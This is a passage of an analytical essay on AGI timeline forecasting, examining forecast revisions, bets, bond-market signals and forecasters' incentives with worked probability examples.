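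Given this concession, the disagreement is again about whether anyone can build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory, because they think it needs feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Electrification is not evidence for this claim, because the claim is about constraints on development.

AI does not yet do much of the work of adapting companies to use it. Anthropic has started a joint venture called Ode to bring AI into companies outside the technology industry, and Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that the venture sends Anthropic's engineers to work inside them. If Claude could reorganise a bank by itself, Anthropic would presumably not need to send people. The venture may still shorten the delay, because it offers companies a well-funded supplier to do the redesign for them, which factory owners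 in 1900 did not have.

AI may also speed up the stages before adaptation. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues classify generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", which makes research more efficient, as the microscope did. They find this encouraging for long-run productivity, but note that economies have historically taken a long time to integrate revolutionary technologies.

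Confident forecasts that diffusion will be slow, with adaptation taking at least twenty years, are also suspect if a technology's social effects are hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these effects emerge from complex interactions and tend not to be predictable from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not materialise.

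### Growth under rapid AI progress

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and co-authors (2026) surveyed economists and other groups. They asked for forecasts both with and without the assumption of rapid progress in AI by 2030. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by less than 5% a year.

Growth of 4% a year would double output in about 18 years, compared with 35 years at 2%, so a forecast like this still implies that AI will matter. But the United States grew at more than 4% a year in the 1960s, so the forecast falls well short of an economic singularity. The economists evidently assumed that factors other than AI's abilities, such as slow adoption and scarce physical inputs, would hold growth back.

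The economists' growth forecasts may be too low. People often find it hard to reason from an assumption they don't believe, so an economist who doubts rapid progress may answer as if AI had improved only a little. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities, though they did better on its economic effects. But the modest growth figures are no reason to expect AGI late, because the economists were asked to assume rapid AI progress, not to estimate how likely it is.

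### From slow diffusion to AGI dates

In his July talk, Narayanan distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and says that none of these implies any of the others. He thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in a laboratory without immediately putting anyone out of work. He also thinks that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved.

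He does expect humanlike AI to be a long way off, but for a different reason: he thinks AI is less creative than people. He said that models seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between apparently unrelated problems. Three months later, number theorists found that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis connected old ideas in unexpected ways. The proof weakens his case for late AGI but doesn't affect his case for slow diffusion.

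The joint text has also become dated. In November 2025 both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", with median forecasts between 2030 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They changed their minds because of evidence about research inside AI companies, where slow adoption by hospitals or banks has little effect.

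Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. AI companies fund research partly from revenue and partly from investors' money, and both would shrink if customers stopped seeing results. Flat earnings at most firms therefore suggest that research funding could fall in the later 2020s, though AI companies' revenue growth in 2026 shows no sign of this yet. If AGI also requires experience from real workplaces, slow adoption would limit how much of that experience is available.

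Slow adoption might also be evidence that AI is less capable than benchmarks suggest. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and thinks the weak results of 2026 are twice as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as they are if it will. The forecast should fall to about 18%. A forecaster who believes more strongly in speed limits should lower the forecast less, because firms would be slow to benefit however close AGI was. If the weak results are only 1.2 times as likely, the forecast falls only to 26%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't easily argue both that adoption depends mostly on obstacles outside the technology and that slow adoption shows AGI to be distant.

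Evidence of slow adoption affects forecasts of fast economic transformation much more than forecasts of AGI itself. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2029, and thinks it would then have a 60% chance of transforming the economy within three years, should give at least a 30% chance to a transformed economy by the end of 2032. If this forecaster lowers the 60% to 10% because of David's evidence on factories, the chance of transformation by this route falls to 5%, while the 50% for AGI can stay the same.

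## Judging a forecast before its date: revisions, bets, prices and incentives

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2029 yet, but people can check whether a forecaster's successive dates are consistent with each other, what odds the forecaster accepts, and whether investors act as if they agree. These checks can expose inconsistency and claims that forecasters won't bet on. However, a consistent forecaster who bets on his beliefs may still have the wrong date.

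### Revisions should not be predictable

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2029, and an important report is due next month. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the report will raise her forecast to 70% and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 30%. The average of her possible later forecasts is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which matches her current forecast. If a disappointing report would lower her forecast only to 38%, the average would be 46%, and she should forecast 46% now.

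The rule applies to her average revision, so she can know which way her forecast will probably move. She thinks she will probably lower it a little next month, which is consistent with the rule because she might instead raise it a lot.

Changing a forecast often is not a fault either. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a consistent forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes up to the time the question is settled sum to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 40%, that average is 0.24. Fifty changes of one percentage point add only 0.005 to the sum. Four swings between 30% and 60% add 0.36, which is already above the average, so a forecaster who regularly moves this much is probably overreacting to news.

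Most AGI forecasters publish medians, which don't obey the same rule. If AGI had a 21% chance of arriving every year, the median wait would always be about three years, and the published date would move back by a year each year until AGI came. So a median that moves later at about that speed needs no special explanation.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published enough forecast dates to test. The table gives their median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The rows up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April row subtracts a year and a half because the AI Futures Project said its medians had moved earlier by that much.

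| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two models gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding; Lifland allowed for errors in them |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No very fast progress in 2025; corrections to the models |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events behind the *AI 2027* scenario; first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
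| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; much better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 in January 2025, so within a year it had moved about three and a half years later. The passage of time explains perhaps one of those years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a good reason for some of the rest. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was under two and a half hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. Someone who had put weight on a very fast year should have moved their forecast later when it didn't happen, and Kokotajlo did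 so after a conversation with Greenblatt.

Lifland's earlier dates look worse. Between 2021 and April 2025 his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Since medians tend to drift later, five moves in the other direction suggest that he was gradually absorbing one lesson instead of adjusting fully at once. He wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, yet his date kept moving earlier for almost three more years. Kokotajlo's dates had followed the same pattern, moving from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

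Since then the direction of revisions has been hard to predict. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracks several forecasters using a common definition of AGI, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it admits that the definition fits some of them only loosely. In 2025 these forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* argues that if this history suggests how people will revise their forecasts next, they should make that revision now. That is right, but the forecasts have just changed direction twice, so their history is a poor guide to the next revision.

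The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) asked whether the swings in forecasts reflected mood. He observed that timelines became shorter after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then longer than they had been before those models existed. Lifland's median was 2035 in mid-2024, before the first of them, 2032 that December, and 2035 again by January 2026. Some of the later dates probably corrected earlier mistakes, since it would be odd if reasoning models were no evidence at all of faster progress. Some of the movement is probably noise. One forecaster who commented on the AI Futures Project's April update stated his position, then checked his numbers again and gave a different one, admitting that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

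The leap in November 2026 was large but not necessarily inconsistent. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and his model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implied. If such a result raised his forecast to 90%, the forecast would need to average about 48% across the other 96% of possible results. A forecaster can therefore account properly for a possible big surprise even though it barely changes the forecast beforehand. Any error was in the 4% estimate, which Zvi Mowshowitz and others thought was too low given what the laboratories were already saying. Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why their model had missed the acceleration, so they can't be sure that the revised model doesn't have the same problem.

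In August, Lifland and colleagues also decided that all their forecast dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before, and some of them had already been making that assumption while the documentation implied the opposite. A reader who compares dates from before and after August may therefore be comparing forecasts that allow for slowdowns with forecasts that don't.

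### What the newspapers compared

Press reports made these revisions look larger and stranger than they were. In early 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which followed a Guardian article, put *AI 2027*'s date for fully autonomous coding, 2027, next to the new horizon for a different milestone, superintelligence, in 2034. In the original scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary at the time of its release.

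The 2028 date came from a scenario set close to its authors' most likely year, whereas the 2034 date came from a model. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and three other newspapers also treated the default output on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved by less than three years since the scenario appeared.

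The project made confusion easy by giving little prominence to either its old medians or its new modal year. A detailed scenario is also likely to move too quickly if it is built by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. Suppose each of ten consecutive steps most often takes two months but takes six on average because some take much longer. A scenario that uses the most likely time for every step finishes in 20 months. The average total is 60 months, and the most likely total is not much less.

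### What a bet reveals

Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* should think the chance of winning is at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks included writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000.

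For the bet to make financial sense for Brundage, he needs to be at least 91% confident that AI will succeed. Marcus's side makes financial sense for anyone who puts the chance below 91%, even someone who puts it at 80%. The terms are therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but almost no evidence of Marcus's. Both men also get publicity from the bet, which may matter more to them than the stakes.

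A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. In 2024, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Musk did not take it. He may have doubted his prediction, but $1 million is also too little to matter to him. Vasco Grilo, who writes about effective altruism, has offered bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences, such as catastrophes, unemployment and rapid economic growth. People who expect AGI soon can have good reasons to decline these bets.

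Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2029, but expects it to make everyone so rich that an extra dollar will be worth a fifth as much to her as it is today. An even bet of $1,000 on AGI has an expected value of 0.6 × $200 − 0.4 × $1,000, a loss of $280 in today's terms. To break even, she would need to win about $3,300 for each $1,000 she risked. If she expects AGI to kill everyone, no odds would make the bet worthwhile, because she could not spend her winnings.

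Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect after winning, so the other side has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Grilo made a similar bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Grilo paid him €10,000 in advance, and the bet is on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027.

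Caplan's bet returns $200 on his $100, which would be even odds if he weren't also giving up 13 years of interest. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to $129, so he breaks even when the chance of doom is about 35%. The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to save enough to pay. A simpler solution is to bet on something that would happen well before AGI, such as a benchmark score, so that the winner can still use the money.

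### Interest rates as a forecast

A bet paid in advance is a loan, and people trade trillions of dollars of loans in bond markets. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to ask what investors believe. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices reflect available information.) They considered AI that would either raise economic growth to about 30% a year or kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save for later, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders should demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Economists often write the relationship as

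r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

Even a modest probability of transformative AI should noticeably raise real interest rates. If ρ is 1%, growth is 2% and γ is 1, the real rate is about 3%. A 30% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would make a ten-year bond worth 30% less, because only the living can collect on it, and would raise its yield to 6.8%. A 30% chance that AI instead makes people ten times richer within the decade would raise the yield to 6.2%. Stock prices are a less useful guide to what investors expect, because AI could raise companies' profits while higher interest rates made those future profits worth less today.

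Real rates were far below these levels. American ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded around 1.5% when Chow and his co-authors wrote, and they concluded that markets did not expect either kind of AI within 30 years. Yields were nearer 2% for much of 2024 and 2025, but government borrowing and central-bank policy could easily account for the extra half a percentage point. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. There were few releases to study, and other news also moves bonds, but yields should have risen if investors were starting to expect transformative AI.

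Markets may not have priced in AGI. American share prices reached a record in February 2020, when a pandemic was already spreading. Chow and his co-authors answer that anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing at low long-term rates or by betting that rates will rise. This works only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the gains, and few funds would hold a losing position for years while they waited. Rates could also stay low if workers who expect AI to take their jobs save more.

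The bigger limitation is that interest rates depend on how much investors expect the economy to change, not directly on when they expect AGI. Economists surveyed by Ezra Karger's team expected American growth below 5% a year even if AI progressed rapidly. If investors agree, a real rate of 2% is compatible with AGI in 2029. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but weak evidence about when a laboratory will build AGI.

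Traders can bet on AGI itself in prediction markets, but the long wait for a payout distorts prices. Suppose all but a few enthusiastic traders think AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. A trader who buys "no" locks up money for three years. If safe savings earn 4% a year and the market pays no interest, a "no" share that pays $1 is worth buying only below 87 cents, so the price of "yes" can stay at 13 cents, which implies a 13% chance. A contract also needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. If a company's announcement is enough, traders are forecasting announcements, and executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have already said that AGI is here.

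### Who gains from saying it

Company leaders who promise AGI soon can raise money and attract staff more easily. In April 2025, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* made the common accusation that their predicted dates keep getting later. Dario Amodei had suggested in August 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and 20 months later it still seemed to be two to three years away. The accusation is a little unfair to Amodei, because his first window ran from August 2025 to August 2026 and Anthropic's official forecast of March 2025 was for late 2026 or early 2027, a slip of about six months to a year. Musk's record on self-driving cars is much worse. By the commenter's account, he said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was at most about a year away. If each claim meant 80% confidence and the errors were independent, the chance of ten misses in a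 row would have been one in ten million.

A leader's prediction is weaker evidence of what he believes if he would be likely to say the same thing without believing it. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI soon 90% of the time if he believed it and 60% of the time if he didn't. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that he believed it should raise that only to 39% after hearing the prediction. Leaders' claims are still some evidence, because, as the AI Futures Project points out, if nobody inside the companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Some of their announcements are goals rather than forecasts. According to HotNews.ro, Sam Altman called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an internal goal and said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it.

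Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board according to Mother Jones, has called for companies to pause. Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a lower estimate of the company's acceleration than METR did. Hype alone doesn't explain the lower estimate, but a company that has promised burdensome precautions above a threshold has a motive to report a figure below it.

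Yarrow Bouchard makes a different charge, that people who expect AGI soon form an insular subculture whose members repeat ever shorter timelines to each other. There is some evidence for this. Lifland says he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Mother Jones describes a small community in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the organisation whose report changed many minds in November. The magazine also reports that critics doubt how far METR can check Anthropic while depending on the company for access.

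Such connections make a consensus weaker evidence. If the errors of n forecasters have a pairwise correlation of c, their average is about as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

But copying is not the whole explanation. After Bouchard wrote in April 2025, the numbers got larger for the rest of that year. In August 2026, three colleagues who shared a model still had median dates for an automated coder that spanned more than two years. Lifland and colleagues gave the 90th percentiles as April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Discounting forecasts for the group's bias can also go wrong. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people in AI safety were inclined towards short timelines, which helped keep his median at 2060. He now thinks that was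 much too late.

Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun founded a company to build the kind of AI he says should replace language models, so he would gain if investors lost faith in them. François Chollet created a benchmark meant to show what language models lack, and has a company pursuing another approach. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting deep learning, and AGI by 2028 would damage that reputation. Academic researchers whose methods lost out to large neural networks may hope that the field still needs those methods. A reader who dismisses Amodei's views because he owns shares in his company should dismiss LeCun's for the same reason.

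It is better not to dismiss either on those grounds. A person with a motive to say something may also have good evidence for it, and often took the job or started the company because of that evidence. Motive is a reason to check claims that rest on evidence only the speaker can see, such as Anthropic's unreleased measurements, and to ask what the speaker left out. It doesn't affect a score that ARC Prize measured or a proof that a computer checked. In Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company leaders were closer to the truth than superforecasters, who had far less to gain.

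### Two forecasts on a checklist

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition and gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. A month later, Bouchard predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030.

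| | Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Bouchard: no AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | At least as capable as Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines; no agreed test | Thinks and learns as people do, from as little data; no agreed test |
| Probability | "We expect"; no number | Chance of AGI by 2032 far below 0.1% |
| Reasons | Fast progress, partly on evidence that outsiders can't check | Weak results on simple puzzles, little effect on productivity, missing scientific ideas |
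| Signs that should change the forecaster's mind | A deadline only months away | AI replacing workers in several jobs that nobody can reduce to written steps |
| Record | Amodei's forecast of March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months missed its date | No settled AGI forecast; AI has since done far better on a newer version of the puzzles |

The main weakness of Anthropic's forecast is that it gives no probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect", so it can say afterwards that it meant something weaker. Suppose the phrase meant 60%. If powerful AI arrived by early 2027, that would favour Anthropic over Redwood's critic by ten to one. If it didn't, that would favour the critic by only about 2.4 to one.

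Bouchard does give a number, 0.1%, and names a sign that others could look for. But his estimate is so low that it would still be low after the sign appeared. If he saw AI replace workers in several such jobs, and thought this was a hundred times more likely if AGI was near than if it was not, his estimate would rise only to about 9%.
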